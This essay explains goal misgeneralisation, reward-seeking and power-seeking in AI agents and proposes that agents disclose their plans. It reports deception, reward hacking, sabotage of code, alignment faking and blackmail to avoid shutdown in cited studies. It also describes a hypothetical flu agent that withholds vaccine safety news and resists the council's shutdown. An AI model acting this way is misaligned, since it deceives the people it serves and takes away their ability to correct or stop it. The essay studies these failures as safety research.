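# Unexpected generalisation in advanced AI, and the proposal that systems disclose their sub-goals and consequences

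## The problem and the proposal in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now answer questions and also plan and carry out the steps towards a goal a person sets, using whatever tools their operators have connected. A system's behaviour on familiar tasks only partly predicts its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. If it was trained on a narrow range of tasks and is then given a broader goal and more powers, it may pursue that goal by means its makers never saw in training and would not have allowed, including means that take decisions away from the people it serves. One proposed remedy is for the system to disclose its plan before it acts, including its intermediate goals and the consequences it predicts, in terms people understand. Someone with the authority to stop the plan would read this disclosure first.

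People wrote about the danger well before anyone could build such systems, but it has since become a practical matter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), systems that act with tools are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, incidents are increasing, and the field that builds these systems generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices.

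### The basic terms

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. As Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. Programmers do not write the model's rules by hand, so they end up with a program that performs well but have no readable list of the rules it follows.

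*Reward training*, or reinforcement learning, usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might reflect which of two answers people preferred, or whether code ran correctly.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools, to reach a goal. It consists of a model and ordinary software that carries out each action (a web search, a purchase, an email) and returns the result to the model, so that the next step can depend on it. For example, an agent organising flu clinics can book the rooms, whereas a chatbot would only suggest a timetable.

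An agent's *goal* is the outcome that its actions tend to bring about across varied circumstances. The word implies no feelings or wishes. The goal that people write in an instruction can differ from the goal that the agent pursues. A *broad goal*, such as "keep the river clean", names an outcome in the world but leaves the means, duration and extent open, unlike "test the water at the bridge every Monday". A *sub-goal* is something the agent tries to bring about because it helps with the goal people gave it. For example, an agent needs a room to hold a clinic, so getting a room becomes a sub-goal. Developers want agents to find sub-goals for themselves. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's published rules for its models, says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world.

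*Generalisation* is how a system behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. A system can generalise badly by becoming incompetent, as when a translation program produces gibberish from a dialect it has never processed. That failure is at least easy to notice. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Even a change of setting can alter behaviour that looked settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that models often comply with harmful requests more readily when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots.

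A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that some models write before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that skipped this step answered "a sugar cube" and defended it. A model that wrote out its reasoning listed several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Readers of the text can see how the model reached its answer, or at least how it appears to have done so.

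### A city's flu agent

Suppose a city gives an agent the goal "keep winter flu deaths as low as possible". In training, the agent only sent vaccine reminders and scheduled clinics, and it did both well. The city then also lets it spend money, publish notices and advise the council on closures.

Flu spreads where people gather, so the agent forecasts fewer deaths if the city closes the theatres, then the churches, then the indoor market. Its goal gives no weight to the loss of a concert or a funeral, so it recommends the closures. In December a clinic reports a handful of bad reactions to one batch of vaccine. The agent forecasts that publishing the report would discourage vaccination and cause more deaths than the bad batch, so it withholds the report until spring. Some councillors, tired of the closures, now propose to cut off the agent's access to the city's budget and systems. The agent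 forecasts more deaths if it cannot do its work, so it moves money into contracts that the council cannot easily cancel and times its most alarming notices for the week of the vote.

Each of those steps lowers the predicted number of deaths, and may well lower the real number. But the steps also reduce human options, meaning the outcomes that people can still bring about by their own choice. Residents can no longer decide that a funeral is worth the risk, or judge the vaccine on the facts, and the council is losing its ability to switch the agent off. The case is hypothetical, but it requires no malice or malfunction. The training record would not have given any warning, because an agent confined to reminders and clinics has no opportunity to recommend closures or withhold news.

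Sometimes the only problem is a badly worded instruction. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Asking for a clean floor instead would fix this. The flu goal is harder to fix because the city really does want fewer deaths. But the goal leaves out everything else the city wants, and "as low as possible" sets no point at which the agent should stop trying.

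Dropping that phrase would help less than one might hope, because an instruction can imply the same thing without stating it. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. Even for a task this modest, a system that maximises the probability of success, and already puts it at 99.9 per cent, still has a use for every spare bucket, since each could raise the probability slightly. Soares was describing an idealised maximiser, and real agents may stop sooner.

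### Wiener, Williamson and Asimov

Norbert Wiener had already used the broom as a warning about automation in 1960. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science* that May, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that the machine must therefore stay under their control. His evidence was checkers programs that used past games to adjust how they weighted the features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

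The checkers programs still played to win, so they show that a machine can find unforeseen means, but not that it can produce unwanted results. Wiener gave other examples of that. A bottle factory set to run at maximum productivity could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

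Read alone, that line is a demand for well-chosen goals, but the condition Wiener attached to it matters as much. He was writing about cases in which the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is over. People then need timely information as well as the power to stop the machine. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because no signal tells him what position his body is in. Similarly, the apprentice in the fable might drown while still looking up the spell that stops the broom. So there are two ways to be safer: get the purpose right, or get information to people while they can still act on it. Disclosure is an attempt at the second. Wiener also identified its weakness, allowing that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but that this could be long after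 the machine has finished its task.

Science fiction writers had by then considered goals that sound much kinder than maximum bottle production. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), sleek black robots live by a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They arrive in a small town offering free trials. One asks Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, to sign over his property, and when he refuses it tells him, "You have no choice, really." Another stops him for running a light and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a robot driver. It adds that the town will need no police once everyone is under complete supervision. By the end the robots operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy, and Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for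 him to do. William H. Stoddard reads the story as a reply to earlier tales of benevolent robots.

At the start, the robots openly tell Underhill that his industry will collapse, that he must give up his business and that he will have to stop driving. This is close to a disclosure, but it does him no good because he cannot refuse.

Isaac Asimov imagined the opposite arrangement in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov 1950). Four great Machines run the world economy, but small errors keep occurring, such as a canal falling two months behind schedule and a steel company overproducing. The world's leader, Stephen Byerley, suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead thinks the Machines are following the First Law, which forbids Asimov's robots to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.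 She reasons that because the Machines serve everyone at once, the law requires them to protect humanity as a whole. Since losing the Machines would cause the most harmful economic disruption, she concludes that they put their own preservation first and are gently moving people who oppose them into jobs where those people can do no damage. Byerley had earlier asked a Machine about the errors, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that people would be unhappier if they knew the explanation.

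The flu agent follows much the same path, from a benevolent goal to protecting itself to withholding news. Williamson's and Asimov's stories illustrate where a kind purpose can lead if nobody can question how it is carried out, but they are not evidence about real machines. Both writers made their robots as competent and single-minded as the plots required, and even within Asimov's story Calvin admits that she is guessing. Asimov did not treat the result as plainly bad, since Byerley calls it horrible and Calvin answers that it may be wonderful.

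The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold discuss that disagreement outside fiction. They picture an AI that allocates resources in a health system more fairly and efficiently than people can, but leaves senior doctors with less discretion than they have now. They concede that losing some freedoms, such as smoking in restaurants, is no loss, but they doubt that people want life in "a well-curated moral zoo". The concession applies to flu as well, since human health officers also close theatres in bad winters, and are sometimes right to. But residents can find out what a health officer has done, argue about it and vote out the council that employs her.

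### The proposal and what it has to settle

Disclosure would give residents and councillors the same footing with the agent. Before acting, the agent would state its plan, its sub-goals and the consequences it predicts. An *overseer*, a person perhaps helped by software, would review the statement and could stop the plan. Different people and organisations have proposed versions of this idea, and some related proposals cover part of it. In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) argued for an agent that reasons explicitly from a model of the world and a stated set of values before it chooses an action. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to ask clarifying questions and control side effects. A city could take this further by agreeing a *scope of autonomy*, a record of what the agent may do and when it must ask.

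Writing a better goal is difficult. Russell and colleagues observe that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can prove a specification desirable, because "desirable" has no formal definition. People are much better at recognising an objectionable plan than at listing every objectionable plan in advance. The council would never have thought to write "do not delay news of vaccine reactions", but any councillor who saw the delay in a plan would strike it out. This ability to recognise a bad plan is the best argument for disclosure, but it helps only if the delay appears in the plan.

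Whether the statement would mention the withheld notice depends partly on what the system has to disclose. The flu agent might take thousands of actions in a season, and no council will read them all, so somebody has to decide which sub-goals and predicted effects the statement should include. Withholding a notice is an omission, so a plan that lists only actions could leave it out without containing a false sentence. Forecast deaths are easy to ask for, but the agent has the least reason to calculate effects on matters its goal never mentions, such as funerals or trust in the health service.

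The statement also has to be true. It comes from the same trained model as the plan, and reward training can shape it like any other output. If approval earns a high score, training favours statements that win approval, whether or not they are *faithful*, the researchers' word for a statement that reports what drives the system's behaviour. The same doubt applies to the chain of thought, which looks like a ready-made disclosure. The problem is acute for the flu agent, because delaying the news stops working once the agent announces the delay.

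People also have to be able to use what they read. Suppose the city's health officer receives forty clear and accurate pages on the Friday before the first cold week. The agent forecasts flu better than she does, and its last three plans turned out well. Unlike Underhill, she can say no. But if she does, the forecast will include an estimate of the deaths that follow from her refusal, and she will have to explain that number to the council.

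## Why training does not settle which goal a system learns

The officials who trained the flu agent could score its behaviour but not its goal, because nobody can see a goal. Reward training acts only on behaviour, so any goal that led to the same reminders and clinic timetable earned the same score.

Quite a few goals would have led the agent to send the reminder letter in October. The city intended something like "reduce flu deaths within limits the residents accept". But the agent could also have learned "reduce flu deaths by any means that work", "get as many people vaccinated as possible" or "get a good mark from whoever checks the work". It may even have no overall goal, just a habit of writing to people who have missed a jab.

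The differences show in December, when the agent must decide whether to publish the clinic's report on the bad batch of vaccine. An agent that keeps within the residents' limits publishes it, while one that tries only to reduce deaths, or only to increase vaccinations, holds it back. An agent that works for high marks does whatever it predicts the health officer will approve of, which may depend on how likely she is to find out.

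### How rarely two goals need to differ

Suppose two goals call for different actions in 1 of every 100,000 situations, and each training episode presents one situation drawn at random. Each episode then has a 0.99999 chance of fitting both goals equally well, so the chance that 10,000 episodes all do is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.90. This means that about nine times out of ten, training would finish with no evidence about which of the two goals the agent had learned. A 95 per cent chance of at least one distinguishing episode would require about 300,000 episodes. That one episode among hundreds of thousands would have only a small effect on training, and it would favour the intended goal only if whoever scored it noticed the difference.

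This calculation is too optimistic for the city, because it assumes that the agent meets the same mix of situations in training and at work. The flu agent's training included no closures or council votes, so no number of training episodes could distinguish between goals that differ only in those situations.

### Why a model ends up with one goal and not another

If two goals cannot be separated by their training scores, other influences determine which one the system learns. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two. A pattern of thinking spreads during training to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces, and patterns that were already likely beforehand have an advantage. That advantage depends largely on the text the model learned from earlier, which nobody chose with flu policy in mind.

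The spreading has an exact formula. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it and found that it was the equation George Price had published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Give every possible output a number *s* for how much of some trait it shows, and let *T* be the average of *s* over everything the model might output. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω, which is above 1 for outputs that become more likely and below 1 for the rest. The change in the trait is then

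ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term, a covariance, is positive when outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in how much of the trait a given output shows. It is zero for a trait that a reader can see in the output itself, because an alarming letter is equally alarming whichever version of the model wrote it.

Reward enters this formula only through ω, so a trait can become more common without increasing reward. Suppose the flu agent's score counts only bookings, and one letter in ten is alarming. The alarming letters happen to go mostly to older patients, who book readily anyway, so the alarm does not cause the bookings. If a training step makes each alarming letter 20 per cent more likely, their share rises from 10 to 12 per cent, and after ten such steps it is about 62 per cent.

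Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model. It answered arithmetic questions with four options, each accompanied by a suggestion from "another person", and only correct answers earned reward. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and trained each model on 1,600 questions. They then tested it on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right half the time or more ended up following almost all of these wrong suggestions, and the formula closely tracked the change.

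A suggestion that is right half the time is not very reliable, but with four options it is right twice as often as a guess. A model that was better at arithmetic would have gained less from it. The same researchers also ran a simulation with a fixed list of possible answers. In it, a trait that none of the answers showed could not spread, however closely the researchers tied it to reward. The head start matters because training amplifies what a model already does at least occasionally.

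### From a coin to insecure code

The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the coin lay somewhere else, it still cleared the obstacles but ran on to the end of the level, even though the reward had correctly been given for collecting the coin. Shah and colleagues argued in the same year that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention both the coin and a medical example, in which a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

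Those mistakes stayed within one task, but in 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found one that spread to others. They *fine-tuned* a well-behaved model, meaning that they trained it further on a narrow set of examples, in this case computer code full of security holes. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, the model then behaved badly on matters unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, gave tips for making money that involved theft and violence, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Other kinds of behaviour can spread too. When some of the same researchers trained a model to call birds by their 19th-century names, it also began to assert that a woman's place is in the home.

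According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and it predicts better if it can work out what kind of author wrote the text. Later training teaches it to play one character, usually a friendly assistant. Suppose the model then trains on examples in which this assistant slips security holes into people's code. A kind assistant with one strange habit would fit the examples, but a malicious assistant fits them more simply. On this account, training on insecure code can lead to bad behaviour beyond code for the same reason that reminder letters fail to determine a goal. The examples fit several characters, and which one the model adopts depends on what it learned from predicting text.

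Reward hacking can cause the same spread. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's own training. They first taught the model about ways to cheat, through invented documents or prompts, and then applied ordinary reward training. The model cheated, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its trainers' aims, and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent, including the code for the study itself. Safety training with chat-style questions restored good behaviour in chats but not in agent work.

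That model already had information about the cheats, which makes the result less surprising. But models also find loopholes by themselves. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested models in four training games, each with a built-in flaw, such as scoring success by a proxy measure or letting the model evaluate its own work. The models often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

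### Models that work for the grader

Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while *reward-seeking* describes what a model's behaviour depends on. A reward-seeking model has some internal representation of its grader (the person or program that scores it) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically, so developers cannot tell them apart by watching what they do.

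Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reward training.

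The version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second experiment, on 14 coding tests, counts against the explanation that the later version was simply better at acting on anything it had read. When the documents described a conflict between the grader and another authority, later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and company leadership, the size of the shift stayed roughly the same across versions.

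The team also looked at copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that other people had trained to hack rewards. Changing the documents moved these copies' behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so these numbers do not describe the product the public used. As a side effect, both sets of documents made broken promises rarer in the early version, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. The result may also not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, but it is the only replication attempt described here.

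### Why more varied training may not help

The obvious remedy for the coin agent is to put the coin in different places during training. An agent that heads for the coin then earns more reward than one that just runs to the right. A city could similarly train its agent on simulated councils and vaccine scares as well as reminders.

Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy can fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well in any added situation, so training won't penalise it. Variety may even make the problem worse. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues model mathematically how training pressures make traits more or less common. They predict that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

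Training on more kinds of task can favour reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind. If a million episodes are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each kind gets 100,000, which is plenty for learning its particular tricks. If they are spread over 10,000 kinds, each gets 100, and those tricks get very little reinforcement. Working out what the grader rewards helps in all million episodes either way. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, gives the same result even when reward-seeking starts out very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs to dominate by the end, but in the model enough variety always makes it dominate.

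This argument is incomplete, because following people's intentions also pays off across many tasks, as do harmless skills such as arithmetic. If graders reward the intended behaviour in 99 episodes out of 100, a model that follows people's intentions earns nearly as much reward as one that seeks reward, and it may have had the larger head start. Reward-seeking has an advantage only in the remaining episode, where the grader is wrong. How much variety matters therefore depends on how often graders make mistakes. There are signs that they often do, as Astral Codex Ten describes many of the automatically graded tasks used to train agents as apparently malformed or impossible, so that cheating was the only way to score.

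Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes an intermediate position. It argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would favour about equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano is more concerned. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of scoring answers by people's preferences that made modern chatbots possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself.

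Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports Christiano's argument that training moves a system towards whatever earns more reward, which can produce systems that look for loopholes instead of following people's intentions. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, some agents respond by hiding it better. In his account, this conflict escalates until the system treats the restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarises the claim by saying that training produces models that "want high scores".

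Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as "high". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He would put the chance at about 50 per cent if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects the risk to be lower because they will not go that fast, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. His estimates have changed. In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three.

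The experiments support the first steps of this argument much better than the last. Reward training did make o3 side with its grader more often, and models do exploit loopholes. But breaking a promise to finish a coding task is far from overpowering a government. To connect them, Christiano also needs to show that systems will soon be capable enough, which he argued in the second lecture, and that score-seeking will extend to situations far larger than a test. He told reporters in October that incidents so far, such as the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, had done "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He added that the harms might become irreversible if very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks behaved the same way.

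### Why generalisation often goes well

Several findings suggest that score-seeking does not extend that far. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, ones that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that it cheated readily. Yet on requests unrelated to hacking, tests or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused when urged to escape onto the internet.

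The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed something similar in everyday work with models that had a reputation for cheating on benchmarks. The models were overconfident and wrote like clickbait, but they never tried to hack anything. Nostalgebraist suggests that quick habits of style carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate scheming for a score stays with graded tasks. This is one person's impression, and it would miss rare failures. Hacker Opus is better evidence because its makers were trying to produce the bad outcome.

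The coin agent is also a poor guide to what a language model will do. It learned only from the game, so it could learn to run right about as easily as to seek the coin. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want and how officials are supposed to behave. If a city tells it to reduce flu deaths, it is far more likely to learn the ordinary meaning of that request than "reduce flu deaths and hide the news". This is the best reason to think that the flu agent would behave decently in December, even though nothing in its training episodes required it to.

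According to Astral Codex Ten, some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as good news. They reasoned that if a few bad examples can make a model generally bad, it must have a general notion of good and bad, and a few good examples might push it the other way. OpenAI has since tried this by mixing a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness into the usual reward training, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking.

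How the training is framed also affects what a model learns. Evans and colleagues found that a model could be trained to write insecure code without behaving badly in general if the user in the training examples asked for the code for a cybersecurity class. The request gives the code a harmless purpose, so writing it does not require the model to become malicious. Anthropic's researchers used the same idea in their November 2025 study, in a technique now known as *inoculation prompting*. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and it kept cheating but no longer became malicious in other situations. Højmark and colleagues, however, say that the technique helps only partly and can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

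The same training examples can teach models different values, depending on how those examples were explained beforehand. *AI models follow their values better*, in The Decoder, describes a study led by Chloe Li in which researchers trained two identical models on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one model was given documents that explained the preferences as pro-American, and the other was given documents that explained them in terms of affordability. The first model went on to favour pro-American policies, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

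The researchers also used this method to train models on documents explaining their intended values. They then tested the models in scenarios where an agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could respond with blackmail or spying. Harmful behaviour fell from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. But the researchers have not tested whether the effect survives reward training, the stage at which the trouble with o3 arose.

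Christiano and others who think training generally produces systems that work for scores need to explain why Hacker Opus kept refusing to help terrorists and why the effect did not appear in Olmo 3. They can reply that Olmo 3 may have had too little reward training, or the wrong kind, but nobody has shown this. Those who expect training to produce ordinary intentions need to explain why o3 became more inclined to side with its grader as training went on. Safety training might have reversed that, though a model that works for its grader would also do well in safety training.

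In the Hacker Opus study, the researchers told the model that they would grade it and placed a visible grader in its surroundings, and it then did things it had otherwise refused to do. So a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it treats a task as graded. A casual question about flu probably does not look like a graded task, but the city's agent has a number to reduce, a dashboard that shows it and a monthly review, which together look a lot like the tasks on which models learn to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a system in use as a grader, so by their definition the health officer becomes one as soon as she starts approving or rejecting the agent's plans.

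## How a broad goal leads to sub-goals nobody asked for

Suppose the flu agent's training went well, and its goal is the one the city wrote down, to keep winter flu deaths as low as possible. It could still withhold the clinic's report and move money out of the council's reach. It can arrive at those aims while working out how to reduce deaths, without anyone training them into it.

### Planning backwards from an outcome

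A planner starts with the outcome and works back through whatever has to happen first. Fewer flu deaths in February require more vaccinations by December. Those require clinics, which require rooms and nurses, which require money, which comes from a budget that the council can cut. Each of these steps is a sub-goal. Nurses matter mainly to an agent that works on health, but an agent that repairs bridges or runs a book festival would also need money and a council that leaves its budget alone.

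Money, access, information and not being stopped help an agent achieve most goals. Money buys whatever a plan needs. Access, meaning accounts, passwords and permissions, lets an agent do things it would otherwise have to request. Information helps it choose between plans, and free information cannot make a perfect planner worse off, since the planner can always ignore it. An agent that has been switched off can do nothing more for its goal, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

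Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this observation into a general claim, known as *instrumental convergence*. It holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about whether the second part of the claim follows from the first.

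In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to buy "a great TV for a great price". The assistant can use a web browser and make limited payments from the user's bank account. Karnofsky compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which chose moves that fitted into a plan ending in checkmate. The assistant can choose from any action a browser allows, including comparing prices, misleading a seller by email or exploiting a security flaw. Karnofsky does not claim that it would deceive sellers or exploit flaws, and he expects a company that saw such behaviour to train it away. He worries that the company would remove only the tricks it noticed.

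### What breadth adds

Many tasks give an agent no reason to collect money or influence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own abilities would only delay the delivery. The flu goal lasts longer than the milk goal, covers more of the world and leaves more means open.

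An agent has more reason to seek power when its goal covers a longer period, because the added power needs time to make up for the work it delayed. Suppose the flu agent can either prevent 10 deaths a month with its present budget, or spend two months only lobbying for a larger budget and then prevent 15 a month. Over four months, lobbying first prevents 30 deaths instead of 40. Over six months, both plans prevent 60. Over a year, lobbying first prevents 150 instead of 120. A city that asks for results by the end of January therefore gets a different plan from one that sets no end date, even though both want to prevent flu deaths.

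A wider goal also gives the agent a reason to influence more people. Train passengers can bring flu into the city, so an agent responsible for reducing flu deaths there has a reason to influence school closures in the next town. If the goal covers the whole country, ministers, newspapers and drug companies all make decisions that affect the result, so influencing each of them would help.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of things an agent can do. An agent with three tools can form 81 different sequences of four actions, while an agent with 20 tools can form 160,000. Most of those sequences would be useless, but a list of forbidden plans written for the first agent will cover very little of what the second can do.

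The case for concern in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) centres on broad goals. The paper argues that systems with broad, misaligned goals would behave as people prefer for as long as they predicted that supervisors would penalise anything else, and would seek power more directly once they detected that training was over. This argument depends on systems having such goals, and the evidence on training does not settle whether they would.

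### Putting a number on power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave "power" a mathematical definition. They treat it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, an agent moves step by step between *states*, the situations it can be in, and a *reward function* R gives each state a number for how good it is. Since nobody knows which goal the agent will have, they treat R as random. The power of a state s is then

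POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect if it starts in s and always chooses perfectly. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front converts a total over endless steps into an amount per step.

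A state that leads to only one end state, where the agent stays for good, has power 0.5 if the end state's reward x is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The agent collects γx + γ²x + γ³x + …, which adds up to γx/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ, the fraction in the definition of power, gives x, and the average of x is 0.5.

Suppose the starting state leads to three end states whose values are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best of them, so the state's power is the average of the largest of the three numbers. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the largest has probability density 3x². Its average is the integral of x × 3x² from 0 to 1, which is 0.75. With n end states the average is n/(n + 1), so the first few extra options add the most.

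The same setup shows why staying on usually serves a goal better than shutting down. If shutdown leads to one end state and staying on leads to three others, and each of the four is equally likely to be the best, then staying on is the right choice for three out of four random goals. If staying on leads to 99 end states, it is the right choice for 99 out of 100.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that does not require independent reward values. It considers every possible way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of all the options another action leads to, and no third action leads to either region, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exits, so staying on leads to the larger region.

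Even in this mathematics, more power is not always the better choice. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of random goals. This can happen when the state with more power takes much longer to reach. For example, a nearby junction might have two exits and a distant one three, with two of the distant exits leading to the same places as the nearby ones. A driver who dislikes delay goes to the distant junction only if its third exit is the best, which is true for a third of random goals.

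### What the theorems leave out

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with many of his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict what an agent will do, one needs to know what it would have to give up or risk to get power, and what else it could be doing.

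Gallow then tests the claim with an agent whose desires are random and which may care about anything, including the act itself. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, however elaborate the choice. In more complicated decisions, it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. In many decisions it is also more likely to preserve its present desires. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources or to survive.

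Gallow shows that a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In one example, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. Every complete plan except taking the safe option immediately starts with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

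Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how much power the theorems predict an agent will seek. He gives himself as an example: he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe depend on agents that would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want. Avoiding shutdown is far less extreme, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity.

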